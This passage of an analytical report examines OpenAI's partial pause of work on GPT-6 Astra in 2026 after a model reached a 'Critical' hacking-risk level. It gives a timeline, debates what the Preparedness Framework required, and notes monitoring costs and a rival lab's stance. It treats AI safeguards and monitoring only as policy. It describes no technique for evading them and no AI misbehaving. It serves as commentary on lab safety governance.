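| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, until it could secure them; paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| August 7 | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking; paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
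| August 18 | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many Astra and hacking-related workloads; continued smaller-scale training |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release; was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

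OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra, and some observers thought the Preparedness Framework required more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level while the company worked out further safeguards.

The framework's wording can support either view. In its table of danger levels, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it said that Astra might be at the Critical level, so it could argue that it had already specified what the framework required. It's less clear whether those controls met the Critical standard.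 A technical lock wouldn't have settled the matter, because a server can't determine whether a company has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI reported that the slowdown significantly delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Meanwhile, Anthropic was saying publicly that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore accepted delays and extra computing costs while its main rival carried on. Anthropic had argued that unilateral commitments made less sense in that situation.

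But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, so it might have paused even without a framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the commitment may not apply to the next model.

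Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Freedman said how long future efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify that their models are aligned.

*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* is more pessimistic, arguing that a pause of a few weeks won't mean much if a lab can move a generation ahead as quickly as OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed that it had been training another, stronger model since August 28, the day the large run restarted. Eight days later, a swarm of 10,000 agents running that model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics.

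OpenAI also slowed down publicly. Journalists were covering the Hugging Face attack, the company had told the White House it would delay Astra, and it could expect some credit for being careful. A quiet change to a classifier's cutoff would not get this scrutiny.
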